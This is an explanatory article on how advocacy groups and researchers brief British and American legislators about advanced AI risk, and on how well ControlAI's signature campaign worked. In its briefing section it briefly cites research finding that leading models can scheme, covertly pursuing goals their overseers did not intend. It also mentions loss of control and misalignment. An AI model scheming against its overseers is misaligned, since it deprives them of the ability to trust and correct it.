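# How nonprofits and universities brief legislators on advanced AI risk, and how well it works

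## How do legislators learn about AI, and why does academic research seldom reach them?

Advanced AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. The term covers deliberate misuse, loss of human control over systems that act on their own and, on some views, human extinction. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Legislators in the United States, Britain and elsewhere now have to decide what rules, if any, these dangers call for, and few of them have worked in AI or a related field. Nonprofits, universities and advisory bodies try to inform them. Some testify in public or write assessments. Many prefer briefings, which are meetings, usually private and off the record, where outsiders explain an issue to a legislator or an aide.

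Experts disagree about how serious the risk is, largely because the worst cases involve systems that nobody has built yet. The House of Lords Library, which prepares background papers for members of the UK's upper house, says experts have identified theoretical pathways to loss of control, but the likelihood and impact remain uncertain. In 2023 AI scientists, Nobel laureates and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that some British parliamentarians suspect the company heads of hyping their products to attract investment. García Martínez replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the same warning, which addresses the charge of hype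 but leaves open how likely the danger is.

Lawmakers are proposing AI laws before experts agree. Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In June, two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a nearly 270-page draft framework for governing the most capable models, which someone in each office has to read.

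### Inside a legislator's office

In Congress, the person who researches issues and advises a member on positions is usually a staffer. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath list the usual ranks, from most to least influential, as chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and then interns and fellows. This order is only a rough guide, since members run their offices as they like, and an intern who knows a subject well can have real influence on it.

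Orpheus, who met staffers in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, dealt mostly with assistants and correspondents. Most thought AI was important but had too many other priorities to have learned about it. They wanted to know what a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) was and how many companies were building the most advanced AI. Three years later, staffers may still get little direction from their bosses. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staffers arrive saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no further instructions.

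One advocate for AI safety laws has estimated how much time a legislative staffer has for a single AI proposal. Suppose the staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics. AI, as one topic, gets 25 hours. If 25 AI proposals compete for those hours, each gets one hour, or perhaps 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. These figures are round guesses by someone arguing for more spending on advocacy, and nobody timed any staffers. But even if the true figure is four times higher, the staffer has at most two hours to understand a licensing scheme for a technology he or she may never have studied.

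García Martínez found that a typical British MP's office has three to five staff, many of them occupied with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had two to four, and some members of the House of Lords had none. Official figures for MPs are higher. The core budget assumes five full-time staff, and many MPs employ more, according to Charlotte Nichols (2026), in *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, a written answer on behalf of the committee that oversees the body funding MPs' offices. That body has told a committee of the UK Parliament that some offices now choose to have 10 or more people. Headcount is a poor measure of capacity for AI policy, however, if most of the extra staff are answering letters about housing and benefits.

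García Martínez judged that 80–85% of the parliamentarians ControlAI met between late 2024 and May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. One staffer thought AI was "only good for chicken recipes". The parliamentarians had agreed to a meeting about AI, so the average member may have known less.

### Where the information comes from

With so little time, legislators rely on other people for information. A member who has not studied a bill can follow a trusted or better-informed colleague, which is known as cue-taking. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were more willing to engage when they could see that the public cared, and so brought opinion polls and press articles to meetings. Members often asked to keep the articles. Companies also brief legislators, and Transformer reports that these briefings fill a gap where independent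 expertise is missing.

Congress also gets research from the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which both work for it. GAO's science and technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Neither agency fully replaces the Office of Technology Assessment, a specialist agency that Congress abolished in the 1990s. Legislators' offices can also turn to academics, think tanks and nonprofits, but the office has to seek out these experts or the experts have to approach the office.

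Legislators and their staff also get information from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives, and that Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity was buying up homes. Staffers use chatbots to reduce their reading. One on a Senate committee told the Washington Examiner about using ChatGPT to summarise agency reports of 40 or 50 pages, and reading the full text only if something in the summary stands out. That office would probably handle a long paper on AI the same way.

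### The two communities

Academic research is at a disadvantage on most of these routes. The standard explanation dates from the 1970s, when scholars who studied how governments used research concluded that academics and policymakers formed two poorly connected communities. According to this theory, the two groups follow different rules, speak different languages and earn different rewards. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, a later re-examination of the theory, traces it to Caplan's work of 1979 and Dunn's of 1980.

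The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) contrasts researchers, who want a reliable account of the world with its complications left in, with policymakers, who want a feasible answer to a pressing problem. Researchers also speak in probabilities, while politicians prefer definite statements they can repeat. The conclusion that loss of control over AI is possible but of unknown likelihood is acceptable in a journal, but it is little help to a staffer who has to recommend yes or no within days.

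Even basic terms may have to be defined first. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, the first question Avin, Sundaram and colleagues had to answer was what they understood "extreme risk" to mean.

Research and politics also follow different timetables. Elections, scheduled debates and sudden crises set the pace of politics, whereas the National Research Council notes that societies learn about complex problems much more gradually. With AI, the systems being studied may also be out of date before the study appears.

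Academic research seldom reaches legislators in large part because researchers and legislators do not know each other. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, treat this lack of personal ties as one of the main causes and blame universities for much of it. Teaching, research and service fill an academic's week. Policy work earns little credit towards promotion, and few researchers are trained in how a legislature works or have any occasion to enter one.

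The National Research Council grants that the theory has a "crude truth" but points out that it yields a long list of obstacles and no way to tell which matter most. The theory also has no obvious place for companies, a serious omission in the case of AI. Many of the people who understand the technology best belong to neither community because they work for the companies that the rules would regulate, at salaries Congress could not match.

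The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge has tried to apply this thinking to catastrophic risks. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, is written for researchers who want to engage with policy. It collects academics' views and case studies, identifies institutions with an interest in such risks, and includes a checklist and step-by-step guidance. CSER's *Building a Science-Policy Interface* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023) drew on people from more than 30 organisations in Asia, America, Africa and Europe. It argues that networks and communities of practice pull in different directions, which often stops scientific findings from leading to action.

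The 1970s account describes a single gap between two groups, but a risk that crosses borders involves many governments and disciplines, with gaps among the researchers as well. The Cambridge work is mainly practical guidance based on the experience of people trying to reach policymakers. Evidence of how legislators see the problem has to come from legislatures.

### What legislators say gets in the way

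For *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023) interviewed 24 people in Sacramento, nearly all of them in 2019, about the use of non-partisan research in health policy. Only three were legislators, while twelve worked in legislators' offices, six were legislative researchers and three were outside policy experts. The study therefore mostly reflects the views of staff in one state, and it doesn't cover AI.

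Interviewees first cited a lack of time. A single hearing could cover 25 to 30 bills, and academics answered questions more slowly than lobbyists did. Term limits and low pay caused staff turnover, and departing staff took their knowledge of where to find good research with them. Many staff also could not understand the research. One research staffer with a social science degree said of technical studies, "We don't use research if we can't really digest it", and added that lobbyists were really helpful. Another interviewee knew that the University of California must have relevant experts beyond the usual few but had no way to find them.

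Other obstacles were political. Committee chairs picked the expert witnesses and recommended how members should vote, and party leaders could cut the office funding of members who broke with them. On controversial questions, interviewees said, political calculation often outweighed research, and better academic writing would not change that. A well-run briefing on AI can help with problems of access but does very little about these political obstacles.

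Interviewees did trust two bodies: the California Research Bureau, part of the state library, and the California Health Benefits Review Program, a university-affiliated agency that analyses proposed health insurance mandates. Both have funding independent of the legislature, forbid staff to disclose their politics at work and make no policy recommendations. Republicans and Democrats disagreed, however, about how to choose witnesses. Republicans wanted objective criteria, while Democrats feared giving a platform to "pseudo-scientists". That disagreement would be harder to settle on AI, where experts themselves are divided.

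British parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez, a campaigner, that they wanted to learn more about AI but lacked the time, and several said that technology firms often lobbied them about its benefits. The same complaint came up in Sacramento. The British evidence only partly confirms it, because people have reason to be polite to a campaigner and lack of time is an easy excuse.

### What counts as using research

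Whether research "reaches" a legislator depends on what counts as use. The National Research Council lists five kinds of use, four from Carol Weiss's often-cited classification and a fifth that others have added.

| Kind of use | What happens | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Research bears directly on a decision | A committee studies test results to decide which AI models a reporting rule should cover |
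| Conceptual | Research changes how someone sees a problem | A minister cites a scientific report in warning that danger may come from AI models themselves, not only from people misusing them |
| Tactical | Someone cites research for or against a proposal | A senator quotes a study of deceptive AI to defend a bill he or she already sponsors |
| Imposed | A rule obliges officials to use research | A statute requires an agency to base its AI safety rules on published evaluations |
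| Symbolic | An institution gathers research it does not mean to heed | A committee commissions an AI study to put off a vote |

Only the second example is real. García Martínez recounts that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, gave that warning at the 2025 Munich Security Conference and cited the International AI Safety Report. Even this case is hard to classify, because Kyle may have learned something from the report or may have cited it to support a view he already held. The National Research Council doubts that users of research can always tell the difference.

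Direct use of research is rare. Weiss thought it took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". The National Research Council quotes an estimate that federal programmes backed by evidence of effectiveness accounted for less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011. Ashtari and colleagues cite an analysis of 107 model public health laws, in which sponsors had supplied scientific information for only 6.5% of the new laws.

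These figures count only documented uses of research. Weiss suspected that research more often has a gradual influence, as its ideas shape how officials define a problem, and citation counts would miss this. Weiss also warned that ideas can reach officials oversimplified or wrong, a result Weiss called "endarkenment". People who expect AI to change the world within a few years also think they do not have time to wait for such gradual influence.

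Scientists complain that politicians use research tactically, quoting whatever suits them. The National Research Council is less critical of this practice because once one side argues from evidence, the other finds that evidence harder to ignore.

### Brokers, advocates and intermediaries

An honest broker sets out the range of policy options without pressing for one, while an advocate informs legislators to win support for a particular policy. Scott and colleagues want scientists to be honest brokers, a role they distinguish from lobbying on specific legislation and from applying political pressure. California's health benefits programme is close to a pure honest broker. ControlAI is an advocate because it explains the risk and then asks the parliamentarian to support its campaign in public.

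Legislative offices probably want both a neutral source to check the facts and somebody with a bill. The California interviews suggest that legislators want brokers, but staffers kept asking Orpheus whether there was draft legislation to look at. Orpheus came away thinking that people take visitors more seriously if they bring some. An even-handed list of options still leaves an overworked assistant with most of the work.

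Intermediaries, called "boundary spanners" in the research literature, connect researchers with legislators and translate between them. In the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a model that Scott and colleagues developed and have tested in randomised trials, staff first ask a legislative office what it is working on and what evidence it needs. The staff then search a network of researchers for a match, arrange the meeting and train the researchers to inform without lobbying. In an early pilot, most participating researchers gave about six hours each, which an academic who gets no credit for policy work might still spare.

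The National Research Council distinguishes brokering from translation, which repackages findings in plainer terms and sends them one way. Brokering is a conversation in which the legislator's questions can change what the researcher looks up. But the intermediaries the council describes need not be neutral. They include think tanks and groups organised around a political persuasion, so a staffer who gets a prompt, readable answer about AI from one of them still has to find out what other aims that organisation has.

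## How does a private briefing on advanced AI risk work?

Private briefings seldom leave a public record, so outsiders know about them mostly from advocates' accounts of their own meetings. Orpheus met congressional staffers 50 to 70 times in May and June 2023. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone. Neither account includes the lawmakers' side. Both briefers judged meetings by what people did afterwards, such as introducing a colleague, because they learned little from polite thanks.

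### Getting the meeting

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so ControlAI started emailing members who had shown no such interest, and more of them agreed to meet than García Martínez had expected. Cold emails cost almost nothing, and an MP with nobody on staff to research AI has some reason to accept a free 45-minute explanation. Orpheus did much the same in Washington with a mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. The short email described the Center for AI Safety in a bullet point or two and said Orpheus was working on a response to a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability, which was a plausible reason for a stranger to write.

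Many emails get no reply. García Martínez kept writing to people who had ignored one or two messages, reasoning that success depends on being near the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some people said thank you. The *US Lobbying Guide*, written by the campaign group PauseAI for citizens with no lobbying experience, recommends phoning a congressional office after two weeks of silence and allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting. A volunteer who first writes after a vote is scheduled may therefore be too late. The guide also ranks a video call with the Washington office above a visit to the local one, because local staff mostly deal with constituents' problems.

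Before the meeting, the briefer looks up what the legislator has said about AI, which committees they sit on and which bills they have backed. In Britain, the briefer can easily search Hansard, the official record of debates. García Martínez found that a member's personal background changed a meeting more than whether they were Labour or Conservative, despite having expected party to matter most. Examples included a computing degree, past work on environmental problems and a child with a job in technology.

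In the US, briefers will probably meet staff rather than the legislator, but these meetings are still useful. In *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez recommends trying new arguments on staffers first because they ask more questions and admit what they don't understand.

### Explaining the risk

García Martínez opens by describing the 2023 statement on extinction risk and showing the lawmaker the list of signatories, pointing out Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians remark that Bill Gates signed it too. They then want to know why these people are worried, and the briefer can answer that. If a visitor instead opens by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and an unknown nonprofit employee has to prove it from scratch. Orpheus also used the statement once it came out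 partway through the Washington trip.

A list of serious people who are worried doesn't show that they are right, so the briefer still has to give the reasons. Briefers usually start by correcting many lawmakers' assumption that if an AI system does something, an engineer must have programmed it to. ControlAI does this with the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Developers train a neural network on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and inspecting the result tells them little about why it behaves as it does. García Martínez quotes a figure that lawmakers can easily remember, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who casually guessed on a podcast that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work.

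García Martínez waits until then to bring up loss of control. One example is a 2024 experiment in which Meinke and colleagues found that leading models could scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal their overseers did not intend. If the briefer mentions scheming too early, listeners tend to think the system would have to be conscious or evil, and the briefer spends the rest of the meeting correcting that.

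García Martínez also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials before they sell a drug, so AI developers should have to demonstrate safety too. The comparison can sidetrack the meeting into talk about bridges. A more serious problem is that engineers know how to test a bridge, but nobody has an agreed test that would show a superintelligent system to be safe. Requiring proof of safety would therefore work more like a ban than an inspection. ControlAI does want a ban, but a legislator who agrees with the bridge example may not realise that the argument leads to one.

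The explanation also has to be short enough for a member to repeat, because a member who backs a campaign will have to defend it to constituents and colleagues, and cannot just say that the briefers were persuasive. One reader of the 2025 account passed on similar advice from civil servants, who said to explain things as if to a 12-year-old and leave the politician with one or two points.

### Questions and honest answers

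Staffers asked Orpheus for more about extinction, or asked about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. British parliamentarians raised other objections. Volunteers can now bring prepared answers. Torres (2026) publishes two printouts made with material from ControlAI and PauseAI: a four-page *AI Safety Briefing* for the congressional office and a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the visitor. The replies below come from the cheat sheet and from García Martínez.

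| Objection | Usual reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board would stop a dangerous system | Boards do not always prevent harm | Whether a regulator would do better |
| We could not even control social media | That is why rules must come before release | Why legislators would act sooner this time |
| China will carry on regardless | Uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, and rivals agreed arms treaties in the Cold War | How inspectors would find secret AI development |
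| Other problems are more urgent | Rules take years to negotiate, and companies expect human-level AI in two or three | What follows if the companies are wrong about the date |

One of the prepared answers is wrong. If a lawmaker says that experts disagree, a visitor following the cheat sheet will reply that they disagree only about how soon the danger will come and how large it is, with 10% as the lowest estimate. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who themselves want action on AI risk, cite research in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in which experts consider catastrophic outcomes unlikely. A staffer who checks the 10% figure will have good reason to doubt whatever else the visitor said.

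García Martínez advises briefers to say when a question is outside their expertise and how sure they are of each claim. Lawmakers often meet confident people who want something from them, so confidence alone does not impress them much. Admitting ignorance on one point also makes a firm answer on another more believable. Briefers still need to know their own subject in detail, or their modesty will look like a lack of preparation.

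### The request and the follow-up

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single MP cannot stop a company from training a model, and someone who learns of a huge danger but can't act on it will probably return to local issues such as the bus service. García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier.

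ControlAI's British campaign mainly asked parliamentarians to support a public statement. The statement cites the experts' warning about extinction, says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. As parliamentarians learned more, ControlAI began to argue for prohibiting superintelligence. In the United States, it helps citizens ask their representatives for legislation prohibiting superintelligence. PauseAI suggests that visitors ask whether the legislator will cosponsor a particular bill, and warns that the staffer will probably promise only to get back to them.

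During the Washington trip, Orpheus was still working on the response to the federal agency, a proposal to license advanced AI that eventually ran to more than 20 pages. In hindsight, Orpheus would have written something much shorter and brought a one-page summary and draft legislation from the start. A legislative assistant usually has to persuade somebody more senior, who may read one page but is unlikely to read 20. To draft legislation, the visitor also has to decide who needs a licence, which agency grants it and what happens to a company that goes ahead without one. The office can then ask its lawyers about specific clauses, whereas it can do very little with a general call for licensing.

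The visitor should also know which clauses matter most. García Martínez gives the example of carbon pricing, where someone can give way on the choice between a tax and a trading scheme to win votes only if they think either would work.

Most follow-up goes to a few people. About 10% of the offices Orpheus met were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. Orpheus thinks finding such people was probably most of what the trip achieved. Everyone received the finished response to the agency, and the keenest staffers also got personal messages. Some wrote back with questions or work from their own offices. PauseAI recommends a thank-you email straight after the meeting, a reminder two weeks later and, if there is something new to discuss, another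 meeting after about a month. García Martínez also asks every parliamentarian to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

ControlAI gives every party the same account of the problem and makes the same request. García Martínez's reason is partly moral and partly practical, since lawmakers will eventually notice if the message changes with the audience and will stop trusting the messenger. PauseAI tells volunteers to tailor the message to the legislator's priorities, by raising job losses with a member interested in labour and malicious use with one interested in security. The two approaches are compatible up to a point. A briefer can start with jobs in one office and bioweapons in another if he or she would be happy for each office to know what the other was told. But if the briefer wants a ban on superintelligence because of extinction risk and mentions that risk in only one office,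 the other has not heard the real argument for the ban.

### An illustration

*The meeting below is invented, to show how the steps fit together.*

An MP on the transport committee has used ChatGPT twice, both times for speeches. After a third email, the MP agrees to meet two people from a small nonprofit for 30 minutes. The MP arrives late and offers to get coffee. The visitors accept despite the queue, as a colleague of García Martínez's once did, because declining would make it look as if they only wanted a signature.

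One visitor asks what the MP has heard about AI. The MP talks about deepfakes, because somebody made one of a local councillor last spring. The visitor agrees that this is a real problem, says they have come to discuss another, and hands over the 2023 statement. The MP reads the names and asks why anyone would build something they feared this much. The visitor explains that each company expects a rival to build it anyway, and that many of the same people also expect enormous benefits.

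The visitor then spends five minutes explaining how developers train a model. The MP has sat through hearings on aircraft faults and asks why engineers can't just take out the faulty part. The visitor replies that engineers can train the model to behave differently, but they cannot yet look inside and confirm that the tendency has gone. The MP asks how likely a disaster is. The visitor says that nobody knows, that some researchers think it very unlikely, and that the nonprofit considers the chance high enough to need a law. The MP also asks whether controls on chip exports are working. Neither visitor knows enough to say, so one of them writes the question down and promises an answer by Friday.

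With eight minutes left, one of the visitors asks the MP to put a written question to the technology secretary about when the government will introduce binding rules for the most powerful models. A draft is on the back of the one-page summary. The MP does not want to sign anything today but keeps the page for the office researcher and mentions a colleague on the science committee. The visitors email the colleague that afternoon and send the answer about chips on Thursday, with the draft question attached. Two weeks later neither office has replied, so the visitors write to both again.

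### How plainly to talk about extinction

Advocates disagree most about whether to use the word "extinction". When ControlAI first showed some staffers and MPs its statement, which included the word, they predicted that nobody would sign it. García Martínez almost believed them but kept the word because the experts had used it, and more than 100 parliamentarians later supported the statement. ControlAI did not try a milder version on a similar group, however, so nobody knows how the word affected support.

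The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, makes a broader case for bluntness. Its *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, by a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if a briefer seems ashamed of a belief, listeners will treat it as shameful. The author recalls a dinner at which the other guests were asked to speak their minds to an elected official and offered only a mild remark about AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

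The same essay argues that a small request can undermine a large warning. The MIRI author describes California's SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed, as more or less requiring annual safety reports from companies, and asks why people who really thought everyone might die would ask for a report. The author had urged the drafters to be explicit about extinction, but one drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. The author concedes that the veto fits both views, and cites readers' praise for the book as newer evidence. Five of the roughly seven national security professionals approached about the book praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who liked it in private would not endorse it in public, which makes their agreement less useful to a campaign that needs votes.

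In 2023 Orpheus talked about global security risks and listed loss of control among them without making it the main point. Staffers were more open to the subject than Orpheus had expected, and Orpheus came to regret not stressing it more. Some evidence from the public suggests that plain discussion can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, with larger shifts among people who knew less about the subject. An audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, though, and a legislator who takes a meeting as a favour may react quite differently.

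Some legislators react badly. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the senior Democrat on a House committee told Axios that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker, who is not named in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), also thought Congress needed to understand AI better. This is one person's view, but senior committee members have more say than most over what Congress considers. The lawmaker was objecting to a prediction with a deadline. ControlAI's statement gives no date and attributes the warning to others, which may be why cautious politicians could accept it.

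Other advocates would start with harms that people already know. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. This method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction also came last in a Social Change Lab trial of 3,467 British adults, which measured willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 points on a scale where environmental harms scored 100. Jobs scored only 58, so it is still unclear which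 familiar harms to lead with.

The best argument for opening with present harms instead of extinction risk is that they can prompt laws that are later extended to other risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram had shown her. Public anger about her death helped to produce the Online Safety Act, a broad law whose regulator can extend its codes without new legislation. A law prompted by chatbots that harm children might likewise create testing and reporting duties that later apply to more dangerous systems. Still, the essay is about mobilising the public, and its author accepts that ControlAI's direct approach worked on parliamentarians.

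The choice of message also depends on which policy the briefer is requesting. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that Americans supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A briefer who wants incident reporting may not need to mention extinction. A ban on superintelligence was not among the six, and a briefer probably couldn't justify one to a legislator by talking about chatbots and jobs.

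A third way to open a briefing is with national security. Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* argues that defence and intelligence agencies could act faster than a new regulator, because they exist to prevent threats, have no duty to promote the AI industry and already have powers over dangerous technologies. Members of both parties also take security threats seriously. But Orpheus, in a later review of the 2023 meetings, considered the general point about security well established and wanted briefers to explain specific dangers, especially misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The US government usually responds to a dangerous technology by trying to get it before its rivals do. That makes sense if the danger is a hostile country with powerful AI, but if the danger is the AI itself, building it first may only make the disaster happen sooner. A briefer who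 talks about security without explaining this difference could encourage a race.

Critics think that talk of extinction misleads legislators or takes attention from existing harms. They think it makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are, which attracts investment and makes the companies look like indispensable advisers. One commenter on the essay about first sentences, who worries about AI's present harms, refuses to join any movement devoted only to extinction, believing it would help the companies with their marketing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the distraction argument. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment, and that even if warnings did add to the hype, people would not necessarily neglect present harms as a result.

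Experiments on individuals also count against the critics. Hoes and Gilardi studied about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States and found that reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open the effect on institutions, where discussion of existential risk may still influence funding and regulators' attention. A staffer with an hour for AI this month may have to choose between a briefing on superintelligence and one on software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits.

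## What have the briefing campaigns achieved?

Two nonprofits have published enough about their briefings for outsiders to examine the results. ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to sign a statement and counted the signatures. The Center for AI Policy asked congressional staff for binding safety laws, got none, and closed in 2025. Most of the evidence about both comes from people who worked for or alongside them, and some of it comes from fundraising appeals.

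### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI's four-sentence statement mentions extinction, but its wording makes it easier to sign. The sentence on extinction only reports what the experts said, so a parliamentarian can accept it without having a view of the risk. The sentence about national and global security is a stronger commitment. But the statement also praises specialised AI, such as systems that advance medicine, and describes binding regulation as something the government has already promised. It names no bill and doesn't mention a ban, so an MP from the governing party can sign it without opposing the government.

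By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the fullest assessment of the campaign. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Together they were about 9% of the members of those bodies. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees over the period. Only about three of them worked on briefing British parliamentarians, and they started with no contacts in Parliament.

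lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They declare this as a conflict of interest, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's report, its website and conversations with its staff. Anyone can check the signatures, because ControlAI publishes the names, but outsiders have to take its word for the number of meetings and how they went.

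García Martínez describes the first ten supporters as the hardest to get, since early signatories took a bigger risk. Numbers then rose steadily until 40 or 50 people had signed. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. This cue-taking makes a campaign much easier to run, but it also means a late signature is weaker evidence that the signatory has understood the argument.

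The published totals only partly fit this account. In mid-May 2025, about a third of the 70 or so lawmakers García Martínez had briefed, or roughly 23, were supporters. The total passed 100 in December, so ControlAI was gaining 11 or 12 supporters a month. Over the next five months it gained at most 25 more, or about five a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July 2026. ControlAI may have run out of parliamentarians who were easy to persuade. It had also started arguing for a prohibition by then, and may have put less work into the original statement.

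### Who signed without being persuaded at a meeting

The reported success rate also rose. In May 2025 García Martínez wrote that one in three lawmakers supported the campaign after a briefing. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, put the rate at about one in two, and lgonza put it at 48.5%. If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed and 48.5% of all 160 did, then about 60% of the later ones signed. ControlAI's staff probably got better at explaining the problem. But introductions from supporters may also have brought in more sympathetic people, and some lawmakers briefed early in 2025 may have waited months before signing. ControlAI's figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

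Even at the higher rate of 48.5%, briefings don't account for many of the signatures. lgonza writes that the 125 signatures came from more than 160 meetings, but 48.5% of 160 is only about 78 people, so at least 47 or so must have signed some other way. Dividing signatures by meetings gives 78%, which therefore overstates the briefings' success rate. The number who signed some other way is probably larger than 47, since García Martínez's earlier total of 150 meetings included follow-ups and meetings with staff alone. If the 160 do too, briefings directly won over perhaps 65 people.

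The 48.5% excludes politicians who signed by email without a meeting and those who signed in person before the meeting began. Signing by email is easy because ControlAI invites MPs and peers, on its *Campaign Statement* page, to write in if they want their names and faces added. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. García Martínez adds that public statements by supporters drew in people ControlAI had not contacted. Nobody has published a breakdown of the remaining 40 or so.

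How much credit the briefings deserve for these people depends on how they heard about the campaign. If an MP who was briefed then persuaded a friend to sign, the briefing produced two supporters, and the count of 78 is too low. But a peer who replied "yes, add me" to a first email was probably already worried about AI. In that case, ControlAI found a supporter, which is useful to a campaign, but didn't change anyone's mind.

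### Emails from constituents

ControlAI also gives members of the public an online tool for writing to their representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. An estimated five to ten MPs signed because of the emails alone, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs more willing to accept a meeting, and signatures from those MPs would be counted as successes for the briefings.

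The emails can't explain most of the support. They became common only in the second half of 2025, and nearly half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who have no constituents.

American evidence suggests that how people write matters more than how many write. In one survey of congressional staff, 70% thought that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to make an undecided member consider the request. Staff discount form letters, which make up as much as 90% of what some offices receive, because signing a prepared text takes almost no effort and is weak evidence of how much the sender cares. ControlAI's 10,000 emails would come to about 15 per MP if spread evenly over all 650. In the United States, ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages urging representatives to prohibit superintelligence, but it has not reported how many produced a meeting or a supporter. A dozen constituents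 of one undecided member, each writing their own letter, might help a briefer more than thousands of emails spread across the country.

### ControlAI against eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns that used different methods. All eight were well known and fairly successful, which makes the test harder for ControlAI. For each campaign, lgonza estimated how fast it recruited, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. The table gives lgonza's figures.

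| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law |
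| Conservative Environment Network | 130 or more at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a caucus with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK | 375 or more parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined all-party groups on development |
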